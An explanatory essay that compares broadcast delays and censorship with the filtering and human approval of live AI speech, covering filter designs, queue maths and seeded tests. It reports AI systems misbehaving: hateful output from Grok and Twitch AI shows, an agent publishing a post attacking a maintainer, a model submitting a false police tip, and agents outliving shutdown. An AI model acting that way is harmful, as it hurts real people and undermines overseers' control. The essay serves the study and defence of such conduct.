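The loss would be greater if the BBC recorded a set and then never showed it, or if producers began to avoid acts that need the extra work. It is too early to say whether either has happened. Acts with strong political views are most likely to be affected, since those views are part of what makes an act high-risk.

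### A button outside the courtroom

In January 2013, a US military court at Guantánamo Bay held hearings for five men accused of planning the 11 September attacks. Reporters and victims' relatives watched through soundproof glass and heard the sound 40 seconds late. A court security officer beside the judge could mute the feed if anyone revealed classified information, and muting it turned on a red light in the courtroom.

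On 28 January, David Nevin, the lawyer for Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, said the word "secret" at a Guantanamo hearing, and the public lost the feed for three minutes. Neither the judge, Colonel James Pohl, nor the security officer had pressed the button that cuts the feed. "The 40-second delay was initiated, but not by me," Pohl said, according to Truthout's *Secret Censor Revealed at Guantanamo Military Commissions*.

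The Miami Herald's *Guantánamo judge says ‘external body’ was wrong to censor war court* reports the judge's ruling the next day. He found no valid reason to cut Nevin off, because Nevin had revealed nothing classified and had only referred to the caption of an unclassified document. A prosecutor explained that the "original classification authority", the agency that had made the information secret, also reviewed the feed. That agency was presumably the CIA, since the document concerned its secret prisons.

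On 31 January Pohl ordered the government to disconnect any equipment that let a third party cut the feed. *Judge Orders End to Mysterious “Censor” at 9/11 Trial* (Rath, 2013) reports that he said this was "the last time" an outsider would decide alone to cut it. According to *1/31 Hearing #1* (Bennett, 2013), Pohl reasoned that the security officer worked for the court and used discretion the judge had delegated, whereas the outside agency did not work for the court.

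Pohl had to protect secrets and keep the hearing as open as possible. The agency was responsible only for the secrets, so it had little reason to wait for the end of Nevin's sentence, even with a 40-second delay. Its staff may simply have reacted to the word.

The red light revealed the false stop. If the outside button had muted the sound without turning on the light, the judge might have learned of the cut only when somebody in the gallery complained. Even so, his Tuesday ruling did not explicitly order the release of a transcript of the missing three minutes.

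The hidden button also made the defence lawyers suspect eavesdropping. Nevin asked the court to suspend the hearings until he knew who was listening and whether they could hear him talking to his client. The chief prosecutor would not identify the censors or say where they were.

### Why reviewers lean towards blocking

An operator who is unsure about a remark risks either airing a violation or blocking a harmless remark. If the first mistake would cause the operator nine times as much trouble as the second, it makes sense to block any remark with more than a 10% chance of being a violation. Among remarks right at that threshold, the operator blocks nine harmless ones for every violation.

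More generally, if a miss is *k* times as bad as a false stop, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). It falls to 1% when a miss is 99 times as bad. If nobody notices false stops, they do the operator no harm, and the slightest doubt is a reason to block.

After 2004, American broadcasters had strong reasons to err on the side of removing speech. Under the settlements with Clear Channel and Viacom, an accusation was enough to get staff suspended. The National Association of Broadcasters says that CBS paid $300,000 in 2007 to settle an investigation into whether it had failed to suspend people over *Without a Trace*. The fine for the programme itself was still in dispute.

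An indecency complaint over *Saving Private Ryan* could also harm a station that was sure of winning in the end. According to the same brief, the FCC would not process a station's licence renewal while a complaint was pending, unless the station agreed to extend the time limit for a penalty. Some owners who wanted to sell a station had to set aside money for a possible fine.

Vague rules make this worse because they leave operators in doubt about more speech. *Brief Amicus Curiae of the American Civil Liberties Union*, another brief on Fox's side, quotes the Second Circuit's warning that the FCC's test made broadcasters "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". A list of seven banned words is crude, but an operator who knows it can let everything else through.

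Some people can cause trouble for a reviewer who wrongly cuts them off, as Kyle Sandilands did when he walked out of his own show after a reviewer dumped some of its audio. Phone-in callers don't have that power, and neither did the candidate in Vermont. Reviewers are therefore likely to be too lenient with stars and too strict with everyone else.

### How to find a false stop

To check whether removed speech was acceptable, a station first needs a copy of it. A dump erases the delayed sound, so the station needs a separate recording of the studio sound, made before the delay. The networks found out that their employee had been wrong about the song only because somebody checked it later.

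A fair check would mix dumped clips with clips that aired and have someone judge them without knowing which are which. This would reveal both the violations the operator missed and the acceptable speech the operator cut. Reviewing only dumped clips could make a careful operator look too strict, because it leaves out how much acceptable speech the operator let through. The station could also plant clips that sound alarming but break no rule, such as a newsreader quoting a slur in a report about a trial.

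Appeals work only if the speaker knows about the cut. Davies knew what he had said and could compare it with the programme, and the BBC's complaints unit was willing to consider complaints about missing words. An indecency complaint to the FCC can only be about something that aired. If the BBC unit had upheld the complaint about the cut to Davies's words, the BBC could have restored them on iPlayer, where programmes don't have to fit a two-hour slot.

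There is no recording of a guest a producer decided not to invite, or of a debate answer from a candidate kept out of the studio. To count these exclusions, a station would have to keep a list of the people and programmes it turned down as too risky, with the reasons, and ask someone else to review the list.

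## How is AI speech in live public channels checked now?

Software does most of the checking. A filter, usually a smaller model than the one speaking, reads the text and classifies it as safe or unsafe within a fraction of a second. It can cover a channel that never goes off air, which would take about five people working in shifts. The operator still has to decide whether to delay the speech until the filter has classified it.

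Language models write in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Many services stream the text, sending each token as soon as the model produces it, so people can read the start of an answer before the model has written the end. A model that writes 40 tokens a second would take four seconds to write an answer of 160 tokens, or about 120 words. A filter could check the answer once at the end, several times along the way, or after the audience has read it.

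### Holding the whole answer

The simplest method is to hold the answer until the model has finished and the filter has read all of it. The total wait is the model's time plus the filter's time, according to the AI company Writer's developer documentation. The filter's time is usually tiny. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 36 milliseconds per check for its own filter, so the audience in the example would wait 4.04 seconds. If the filter blocks the answer, the audience sees none of it.

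This is pre-clearance by software instead of a committee. A four-second wait is tolerable in a text chat, but an answer five times as long would take 20 seconds, and a virtual streamer would have to fill the silence.

Filters also judge finished text more accurately than unfinished text. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to classify whole answers. It caught 98.3% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1.9% of the harmless ones. When they ran the same kind of filter on answers as they were being generated, it still caught nearly all the harmful ones but wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless ones. The filter had been trained on complete answers and treated each fragment as a complete answer. It also judged the text again after every token, which gave it more chances to stop a harmless answer.

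### Releasing a sentence at a time

SentGuard avoids most of the wait by checking the answer in chunks of about a sentence. The model writes the first chunk into a hidden buffer, and the filter checks it along with the user's question. If the chunk passes, the audience sees it while the model writes the next one. Each later check covers the whole answer so far, so the filter can detect a problem that builds up over several sentences.

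In the example, a chunk of ten tokens takes a quarter of a second to write, so the first words appear after about 0.29 seconds instead of four. Later checks add little delay because they run while the model is writing. Yu and colleagues estimated the total delay by replaying answers that averaged 16 chunks. If the model had to pause for every check, the answer would finish 576 milliseconds late. With SentGuard's overlap, the delay was 36 milliseconds at ordinary speeds and about 100 milliseconds at 320 tokens a second.

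The faster start reduces accuracy somewhat. Across five sets of test conversations, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences and about 97% within six. It wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task, caught about 66% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged about 18% of safe ones. SentGuard is a far smaller model, so training a filter on unfinished answers seems to matter more than the size of the model.

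These figures are sentence counts from the start of the answer, so they don't measure how much harmful text would reach the audience. If the filter misses an insult in the first sentence and reacts to the second, the audience has already read the insult.

The false stops would be a bigger nuisance on a busy channel. If an agent wrote 9,990 acceptable messages a day, SentGuard would wrongly stop about 740 of them at its test rate, while the careful human reviewer in the earlier example would stop 200. SentGuard's true number would probably be lower, because test sets of this kind contain more safe answers to alarming questions than ordinary chat does.

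Large cloud companies offer the same method. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes a default mode that buffers text, checks it and releases it in chunks. Amazon's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar default. For agents, Amazon's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters, or about eight words, between checks. This is quick, but a chunk that short may be only half a sentence.

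A developer who chooses one of these modes may still not have true pre-clearance. Microsoft tells developers to look for an error that means the filters did not run, so text can evidently come back unchecked. Unless the developer writes code to hold that text back, it reaches the channel unfiltered. The BD600+ also lets audio through unchecked when it loses power.

### Stopping in mid-sentence

A filter can also score every token as it appears. Li and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor, which counts the tokens it classes as harmful and ends the answer when the count reaches a number chosen by the operator. As they raised that number towards ten, the share of stops that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from 99% to 91%. They suggest a low number, which makes the filter stricter, for children's services and a higher one for customer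 support.

The largest version missed 2.8% of harmful answers and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. When it stopped a harmful answer, it had processed 18% of the text on average. The harmful answers in the dataset averaged about 416 words, so if each word went out immediately, the audience would receive roughly 75 words before the cut. Some of those words would be a harmless introduction, but the last few would be harmful.

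The tests may overstate the filter's accuracy, because its training and test examples came from the same collection. Its makers also labelled the training words roughly, marking every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. In the SentGuard tests, a different token-by-token filter, Qwen3Guard-Stream, caught about 70% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 9% of safe ones.

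Without a buffer, this is interception with no broadcast delay, so the filter can end the speech only after the offending words have begun.

### Showing it first and retracting it

The fourth method sends everything out immediately and checks it afterward. Microsoft calls this the asynchronous filter and promises a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violation. At 150 words a minute, 1,000 characters take a little over a minute to read aloud.

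Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends this mode for uses such as internal tools and writing assistants, and the slower default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It also advises developers to remove text already on the user's screen if a warning arrives late. In 2024 customers needed Microsoft's approval to use the mode, but it has since become available to all of them. AWS warns that its equivalent can't mask sensitive information, so a stranger's phone number would go out.

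By default, NVIDIA's filtering software sends each chunk of text to the user before checking it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* sets the chunk size at 200 tokens, so a developer who keeps the default settings could let through about 150 words, or a minute of speech, before the filter detects a problem. Changing one setting makes the filter check each chunk before the user receives it.

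The software also carries over only 50 tokens from one chunk to the next, so the filter never checks more than 250 tokens together. It therefore can't judge a long speech as a whole, as the BBC's complaints unit did when it found Bob Vylan's remarks antisemitic "taken in the round".

Spoken words can't be retracted, whereas a message in a text chat can be taken down, though some people will already have read or copied it.

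The table applies each method to the 160-token answer. The error rates come from different tests, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Method | Wait for the first words | What the audience has already received | Errors in tests | Form of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 4.04 seconds | Nothing | Missed 1.7%, wrongly stopped 1.9% (Li and colleagues) | Pre-clearance |
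| Check each chunk, then release it | 0.29 seconds | Earlier chunks that passed | Missed 9.5% in the first two sentences, wrongly stopped 7.4% (SentGuard) | Pre-clearance of each chunk |
| Check each token and stop midway | Almost none | Everything up to the stop | Missed 2.8%, wrongly stopped 2.3% (Li and colleagues) | Interception without a delay |
| Show it and retract it | None | The violation and up to about 1,000 characters more (Microsoft) | Depends on the filter | Interception without a delay, then takedown |

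### A voice is slower than a model

An AI presenter can have more protection than the table suggests. At 40 tokens a second, the model writes about 30 words a second, while a presenter at a normal pace speaks two or three. If the voice starts as soon as the first chunk has passed, it has spoken about nine words when the model finishes writing. The filter can then check the whole answer while 110 words are still unspoken, and the system can drop a bad sentence before anyone hears it. This gives the presenter the equivalent of a broadcast delay of more than 40 seconds, which the audience doesn't notice.

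A text filter works only if the system writes the text before speaking it. Some models produce sound directly, and Yu and colleagues point out that their method does not yet cover audio, where harmful speech may have no clear sentence boundaries. A text filter can also miss a word that looks harmless but sounds like a slur when a synthetic voice pronounces it.

### Two suspensions on Twitch

Early AI shows on Twitch had filters, but these did not always work. In January 2023 Twitch suspended the AI character Neuro-sama for two weeks for hateful conduct. The character had been streaming for less than a month and had said on air that it wasn't sure it believed in the Holocaust. Its creator, vedal987, said Twitch had not told him which remark caused the suspension. He strengthened the filter, and the character now says "filtered" in place of a blocked phrase, which works like a bleep.

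A month later Twitch suspended *Nothing, Forever*, an endless animated parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, for 14 days after one of its characters made transphobic remarks in a stand-up routine. Mismatch Media, which made the show, said its usual OpenAI model had been failing, so it had switched to an older one. It had also wrongly believed that OpenAI's moderation system was checking the scripts. Before the show came back in March, the company worked on adding that system properly.

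Mismatch Media presumably switched to the older model to keep the show on air. It had no indicator, like the ready light on a delay unit, to warn it that the protection was gone. Running one test script containing a slur would have shown that no filter was active.

### Sixteen hours on X

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in some of its public replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text, and said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

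xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed a software update that had been active for 16 hours. The update had not changed the underlying model, but it had added instructions for Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. When users wrote extremist posts, Grok posted extremist replies. xAI removed the instructions.

The word "before" in the first announcement suggests that until then xAI had either no filter between Grok and the public or one that failed. xAI had also promised human checks in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. It said that staff would no longer be able to alter Grok's instructions without review, and that it would set up a monitoring team to work around the clock. Two months later, bad instructions still got through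 and stayed in place for most of a day.

Nobody could have read all of Grok's replies in that time, but carefully reading the faulty instructions, which were a few sentences long, would have taken a minute.

### Harmful messages without a bad word

Filters mostly screen for certain kinds of content. Microsoft's standard categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Two incidents in 2026 involved text that would probably have passed such a filter.

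In February, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post that named him and accused him of prejudice. It later posted an apology. The person running the agent came forward anonymously and said they had not told it to attack Shambaugh and had not read the post before it went up. The post contained no slurs or threats, so a reviewer would have had reason to object only if they knew that it attacked a real person over a routine decision.

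The second message went to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police ask the public for information, and the model filled in the form for a real, unsolved murder. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I may have information regarding this case." The tip also mentioned someone "matching the description in the area". The model left the name and contact fields blank.

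The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective spent time on it. That was lucky, because a genuine witness might also leave the contact fields blank. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent it. They then found it in the website's records.

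A content filter would probably not have stopped the tip, since every sentence was polite and the only problem was that it was false. A person asked to approve the submission would probably have stopped it after seeing the website's address. But nobody was asked, and submitting forms was part of the task in the test Anthropic was running. The test needed either a copy of the website or a rule against pressing "submit".

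Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. The company gave Fortune's readers little explanation of why the tip to a police website took so long to find. It said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and Prokerala reports that it has also restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. Restricting access is easier to rely on, because a model can't submit a tip through a website that is blocked, whereas training only makes the behaviour less likely.

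### Where a person signs off

No person approves Grok's replies or Neuro-sama's lines before the public sees or hears them. The same is true of almost any AI system that answers an audience within seconds. People may be watching, as Neuro-sama's creator vedal often is when he joins the stream, but they can only interrupt or apologise.

Human approval is more common when an agent acts on someone's behalf and can wait. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that the software that passes a model's output to other programs can include approval checkpoints. At a checkpoint before an email is sent, the user can check its recipient, facts and tone.

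Some products let the model decide when to ask the user for approval. OpenAI trained Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, to ask for confirmation before steps such as sending an email. In OpenAI's own tests on several hundred risky tasks, Operator asked about 92% of the time. In the other 8%, even an attentive user would have had nothing to review. A checkpoint in the surrounding software is more dependable because it blocks the email until the user presses a button, whatever the model does.

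Companies that use AI to draft posts for their brand accounts can send each draft to a manager for approval, and the usual scheduling tools support this. The manager would normally check the claims, the tone and anything that might need a lawyer. Companies have little reason to publish how many drafts they reject, so it is hard to tell whether this review has much effect. The best figures on approval come from coding, where Claude Code's users accept the vast majority of permission requests.

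In late 2022, the technology site CNET began publishing personal finance articles drafted by an AI system, and said that an editor reviewed each one. After outsiders found mistakes, CNET checked all 77 articles and corrected 41 of them. Many of the corrections were minor, but some were for basic errors about interest on savings. CNET did not say how many errors its editors had removed before publication, so we can't calculate what share they missed. But more than half of the articles contained errors after a person had approved them, even without the time pressure of a live audience.

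The Associated Press, the American news agency, had an easier checking job when it automated its reports on company earnings in 2014. At first, editors checked every story and logged the errors, and the supplier corrected the software. After a few months, most stories went out with no human check, and output rose from about 300 a quarter to 3,000. The software filled in templates from a table of figures, so an error that had been fixed was unlikely to come back in a new form. A language model can make a mistake it has never made before, and the agency's 2023 rules for generative AI are much stricter. They require staff to treat anything the AI produces as unvetted source material.

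## Which broadcast practices carry over to human approval of AI speech?

A language model's mistakes are hard to predict, so a person still has to check some of what it writes. Broadcasters have long organised such checks, and their ways of planning before a programme and fixing mistakes after it carry over to AI speech with small changes. The seven-second delay carries over less well because it is meant for speakers whose words nobody has seen in advance, while an AI system usually writes its words before a voice speaks them.

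### Deciding what to check

Rating risk in advance works only if the rating determines the precaution. The BBC correctly rated Bob Vylan as high-risk before Glastonbury in 2025, then streamed the set without a broadcast delay. For an AI host, rating subjects and actions makes more sense than rating hours of the day, because viewers can steer the conversation to any subject at any time.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to describe what a bank's AI agent may do. It grades 12 classes of action, mostly by how easily someone can undo them. A draft for a person to read is fully reversible, while an external message, including anything published, is "hard to reverse". It is therefore riskier for an AI to stream a paragraph than to send it to a manager as a draft.

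Ratings also go out of date. Under the same proposal, a model change that could alter tested behaviour normally cancels the rating until someone retests. The makers of *Nothing, Forever* switched to an older model without checking that moderation still worked, and a rule like this would have required them to check. The proposal is a working draft with no results yet, so the case for it rests on failures like that one.

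The right length of delay depends on how long the decision takes. A moderator recognises a swear word in a second, so a seven-second delay is enough to catch it, but finding out whether a local charity has really closed may take several minutes. With text, the operator doesn't have to set one fixed delay, because the system can hold each message until someone decides.

A delay does nothing by itself, as the BAFTAs showed, so someone has to read each held message. The system should also discard the message after a set time, since an answer to a viewer's question is worth little ten minutes later.

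### Who can stop the speech, and on what grounds

Somebody must have the authority to cut a broadcast, but several people at Glastonbury had that authority and the stream continued. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, uses four conditions from Sterz and colleagues to judge whether a human reviewer has any real control. The reviewer must be able to stop or change the action, see the relevant evidence in time, be free to use their own judgement, and intend to do the job.

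Broadcasters have failed to meet each of the four conditions. At the 2004 Super Bowl, CBS's operator had no button to cut the picture. The crew in the BAFTA truck could not hear the first slur. The censor on *The Kyle & Jackie O Show* faced a star who walked out after a dump. At Fox News in 2012, the people who should have been looking for a reason to cut away were probably following the car chase. Nobody has validated the four conditions in an experiment, but they describe these failures well.

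Jarmak audited an approval queue in one of their own systems and found that missing components let scripts skip the wait for human approval. An AI host's operator could run a similar audit in an afternoon. The operator would reject a harmless test message and check that it doesn't go out by any route, then switch off the filter, the approval window and the network connection one at a time to see whether anything goes out. Jarmak advises against testing on the live system, because a failed test would broadcast the message.

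The stop button also has to reach every agent involved. Reid and colleagues describe how agents launched by a supervising agent can keep running unseen after someone shuts down the supervisor. If a stream host delegates its social media posts to another agent, stopping the host might end its speech on the stream while the other agent keeps posting. The remedies are to pass the shutdown signal down to every agent and to give each one a limited lifespan.

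Written thresholds help people use their authority quickly. The BBC promised guidance after Glastonbury, but it has not yet been tested in a comparable case. *The Kyle & Jackie O Show* provides somewhat better evidence, because the lawyers' standing rule on current court cases let a director order a dump in time.

That rule named a subject anyone could recognise. A rule like "Cut the host off if it becomes offensive" would leave a moderator judging each remark as it came, like the BBC's staff. A more useful rule might be to pause the host after two blocked messages about the same person within ten minutes. This is crude and will sometimes interrupt a harmless conversation, but a moderator can apply it alone, and it covers remarks that build up.

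### Checking what the audience receives

The BAFTAs case supports independent monitoring more strongly than any other practice. Nobody in the truck had heard the slur, so neither authority nor a written threshold could have helped.

The person monitoring an AI host should listen to the audio as well as read the text, to catch mispronounced words. Software could also transcribe the broadcast and compare it with the approved messages, to detect any speech that bypassed the approval queue.

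The monitor must be able to reach whoever can cut off the AI's speech, and it must be independent of the system it checks. Reid and colleagues warn that a model used as a judge may make the same errors as the system it is judging. If a company uses one model as both filter and monitor, the second check therefore adds little.

Fast takedown carries over almost unchanged. The BBC's complaints unit called the slow removal of the BAFTA programme a "serious mistake", RTÉ reported. When staff are unsure what a recording contains, it would be better to hide it first and listen afterwards. The company can restore a clip within minutes if the complaint is wrong, but it can't undo a night of viewing. Takedown requires someone on duty with permission to hide material, and a list of where the speech went, including replays, captions and short clips. Viewers might file false reports, so staff should normally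 hide the disputed passage rather than the whole channel.

A safe fallback is easier to arrange for AI than for live television, because interrupting an AI host doesn't leave a performer standing on a stage. A radio delay unit that loses power lets speech through unscreened. If the approval system for an AI host fails, the host should instead go quiet, or play music and lines that a person approved earlier.

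Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent with no human approval but a well-tested safe state to fall back on may be less risky than one that relies on an inattentive person to take over. They infer this from research on automation and driving, not from a trial with AI speech. Their argument also depends on the fallback being safe. When *Nothing, Forever* switched models, a blank screen would have been a better fallback.

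### How a model differs from a guest

Broadcasters can only remove a guest's bad sentence, but an AI host's operator can ask for a replacement. The audience therefore loses less when the operator mistakenly blocks an acceptable sentence, which is a reason to set a stricter threshold for approving AI speech.

Repeated automatic rewriting can let a bad message past the filter, though. Suppose a viewer has coaxed the host into an insult, and the filter misses 5% of possible wordings. If the system keeps rewriting the insult until a version passes, and each attempt is independent, there is about a 40% chance that one gets through within ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). One rewrite is probably enough, and if the filter blocks that too, the host can change the subject. If a person had already approved the message, the new wording needs approval again.

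A moderator can also hold an AI host's joke for 40 seconds without causing offence or a walkout, and the operator can mute the host without first negotiating a contract with it.

Other differences make review harder. A company can run many copies of a model, and a faulty instruction may lead them all to make the same mistake at once. One correction can fix them all, but only after somebody notices the mistake. Reviewers also need breaks, while the copies can run continuously.

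The errors are often harder to recognise too. Naito points out that someone reading a thermometer knows the number is a temperature, but a reader of AI text must first work out what kind of statement it is. This matters because a factual report has to be true, while a guess only has to be plausible. A stream host may report, guess and joke within a minute in the same confident voice. The moderator may also lack the knowledge to judge the answer. Spotting a swear word takes no expertise, but spotting a false statement about how two medicines interact may take a pharmacist's knowledge.

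A phone-in show might get one or two callers an evening who want to cause trouble, while a popular AI host may have hundreds of viewers trying different wordings at once. When one succeeds, the others can copy the message, so the minutes after a violation are dangerous, as they are after a dump on the radio.

### The queue for approval

Suppose one reviewer takes 20 seconds per message on average. Messages arrive at random, so some have to wait. The standard formula for the average time between a message's arrival and its clearance is:

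Average time to clearance = average review time ÷ (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy)

At two messages a minute, the reviewer is busy for 40 seconds of every 60, or two-thirds of the time, and the average time is 20 ÷ (1/3) = 60 seconds. Increasing the rate by 35%, to 2.7 messages a minute, keeps the reviewer busy for 54 seconds of every 60, or 90% of the time, and more than triples the average time to 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200 seconds.

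| Messages per minute | Share of time busy | Average time to clearance | Average number in the queue, including the one under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 30 seconds | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 40 seconds | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | 60 seconds | 2 |
| 2.5 | 83% | 120 seconds | 5 |
| 2.7 | 90% | 200 seconds | 9 |
| 3 | 100% | No stable average; the queue keeps growing | No limit |

The time rises steeply because a reviewer who is almost always busy has little spare time to catch up after a burst. Naito's condition for real review is that volume multiplied by the time per item must not exceed the reviewers' capacity. Here that allows just under three messages a minute, but a live conversation becomes impractical well below that rate.

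The formula assumes that messages arrive independently at a steady average rate and that one reviewer takes them in order without a break. It also assumes that no message expires and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Under these assumptions, about one message in 20 takes more than three times the average, or over ten minutes at 2.7 messages a minute.

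Delays in real chat are likely to be longer, because viewers react to the same events and their messages arrive in bursts. Review times may also vary more than the formula assumes. Suppose 95% of messages take ten seconds to review, and 5% contain a factual claim that takes 210 seconds to check. The average review time is still 20 seconds. But at two messages a minute, the average time to clearance rises from 60 seconds to 135, because other messages wait while the claims are checked.

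Sending the claims to a separate fact-checker solves this. The original reviewer then clears ordinary messages in about 12 seconds on average, and the fact-checker clears claims in about four and a half minutes. If there is no money for a fact-checker, the host can decline to make such claims live.

Extra copies of the host quickly fill the approval queue. If each copy sends a reviewer one message every two minutes, the average clearance time is 60 seconds with four copies and 120 seconds with five. With six, the queue never stabilizes.

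A manager should not judge the reviewer by the queue alone. If the reviewer facing 2.7 messages a minute cuts the time spent on each from 20 seconds to ten, the average time to clear a message falls from 200 seconds to 18. A manager can't tell from the shorter queue whether the reviewer has become more skilled or has stopped reading.

### A plan for one AI host

If an AI stream host produces six messages a minute, reviewing all of them would take two minutes of work for every minute of streaming, so most must go out without human review. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sending a person those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, new or uncertain. Everything a stream host says is external, so the operator needs finer categories to decide which messages a person reviews.

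| What the host wants to say | Treatment | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk, comments on the game, lines a person approved earlier | The system releases it once the filter has passed it | It airs |
| Remarks about a named private person, answers on sensitive news, apologies, posts to the host's social media account | A person approves the exact wording | The system discards it after 90 seconds, or an hour for a social media post |
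| Home addresses, accusations of crime, advice on medicines, instructions for voting | The software blocks it; staff can publish a checked version later | Nothing airs |

If a fifth of the messages need human review, 1.2 a minute reach the queue, and clearance takes an average of about 33 seconds. Meanwhile, the host can tell the viewer it will come back to the question, talk about the game, and give the answer when the reviewer approves it.

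The approval window should show the viewer's message, the people named in the answer and the channel the answer will go to. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, prompts that showed the command but not its effect contributed to 31 of the 290 reports of mishandled files.

The plan depends on the filter sorting messages correctly, since a person never sees an accusation that the filter mistakes for small talk. Somebody should read a random sample of the automatic messages after each stream. A moderator should also watch the stream with a mute button at hand.

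When the queue is full, the system should discard new messages rather than release them unread. Suppose the queue holds at most four messages, including the one under review. At 2.7 messages a minute, the system discards about 16% of them, and the rest take an average of 47 seconds instead of 200. Viewers miss some answers, but the others arrive while people still remember the question.

If the queue stays full, the host should talk more slowly and stop posting to social media until it clears. The operator can also call in a second reviewer. If 2.7 messages arrive per minute, two reviewers sharing one queue would clear each message in about 25 seconds on average, compared with 36 seconds if they had separate queues. If no reviewer is available, the host should keep to small talk and approved lines.

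Some viewers may try to fill the queue on purpose. This could crowd out other people's questions, though it couldn't force anything onto the air. Naito recommends limits on each submitter for institutions such as patent offices. A similar limit would work here, perhaps two held messages per viewer per hour.

### Workload limits and seeded tests

Reid and colleagues' framework requires a maximum sustainable workload for each reviewer, risk level and period. If the work exceeds that limit, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or get more reviewers. The framework doesn't specify the limit. At 90 messages an hour, the imaginary host's reviewer would be busy half the time, and messages would take an average of 40 seconds to clear. Attention often declines within half an hour, so reviewers should also swap with someone doing other work about every half hour.

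Switching from one AI host to another may not help. Yu and colleagues found that when programmers reviewed code from more than one AI agent, approval rates rose by about nine or ten percentage points for each of three agents. This suggests that people carry a habit of approval from one agent to the next. However, the comparison used only 75 pairs of reviewer and agent, and approval rates fell for a fourth agent.

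The framework also lists what to measure, including the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each message, how often reviewers overrule the system, and how many planted errors they catch. Only the last of these directly measures how many errors reviewers miss. Reid and colleagues suggest planting invented failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses. For real past messages, somebody first has to work out the right answer without time pressure, and can then compare it with reviewers' decisions at normal speed.

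The host's reviewer sees about 288 real messages in a four-hour stream. Planting six violations an evening would add 2% to the work and produce 60 tests in ten evenings. If the reviewers missed 12, the estimated miss rate would be 20%, with a plausible range of roughly 12% to 32%. Even a reviewer who caught all 20 planted messages in a smaller test could have a true miss rate of nearly 14%.

Planted messages also make a long run of approvals easier to interpret. Yu and colleagues recommend a second check when someone approves many items in a row. If only one message in 1,000 is a violation, a reviewer who makes no mistakes still has an 82% chance of approving 200 in a row. If planted violations make up another 2% of messages, that chance falls below 2%, so such a run is a good reason to investigate.

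The software must discard a planted test message even if the reviewer approves it, or the test will put a slur on air. The planted messages should also include subtle violations, such as false accusations, because a reviewer who catches every obvious slur may still approve them.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that the testing is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge performance. That would probably also make the results unreliable, since reviewers who fear for their jobs would start blocking anything that looked like a test. The operator should track false stops alongside the results and use missed tests mainly to adjust workload.

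### Is human approval worth having?

The simplest objection is the delay. People can hardly hold a conversation if they have to wait 200 seconds for every answer, and even a 33-second wait would annoy them if it applied to everything.

A more serious objection is that approval becomes a formality. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by what its reviewers do. If the approval logs show people accepting everything by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous, regardless of its settings. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that supervising AI weakens the skills and attention that supervision needs. If a company trains its model on those approvals, the model may learn to write confident, easily skimmed text that tired people accept.

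In Naito's model, if the review workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Naito also rejects the argument that nominal review is acceptable if AI makes fewer mistakes than people, because errors can still increase as volume grows. If the error rate halves while the volume triples, the number of errors rises by half.

Naito cites Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person in an automated system who absorbs the responsibility without having real control. A moderator with 20 seconds per message could easily end up in this position. Jarmak cites Ben Green's comparison of 41 government policies on human oversight, which concluded that people generally could not do what the policies required. Logging a reviewer's name may make the company look careful and shift blame to the reviewer without reducing the risk to the audience.

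These objections are strong against approving everything but weaker against approving a few things. A half-minute wait is tolerable for an apology or a social media post. People also seem to review more seriously when they get fewer requests, as Claude Code's users do with plans. And the operator of an AI host can cap its output with a setting, whereas Naito's patent offices can't easily control how much people submit.

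A human reviewer is most useful when they have information the filter lacks. Anthropic's testers added very little to its automated check on dangerous commands, but almost anyone would have stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police. It makes sense to save human attention for messages like that tip.

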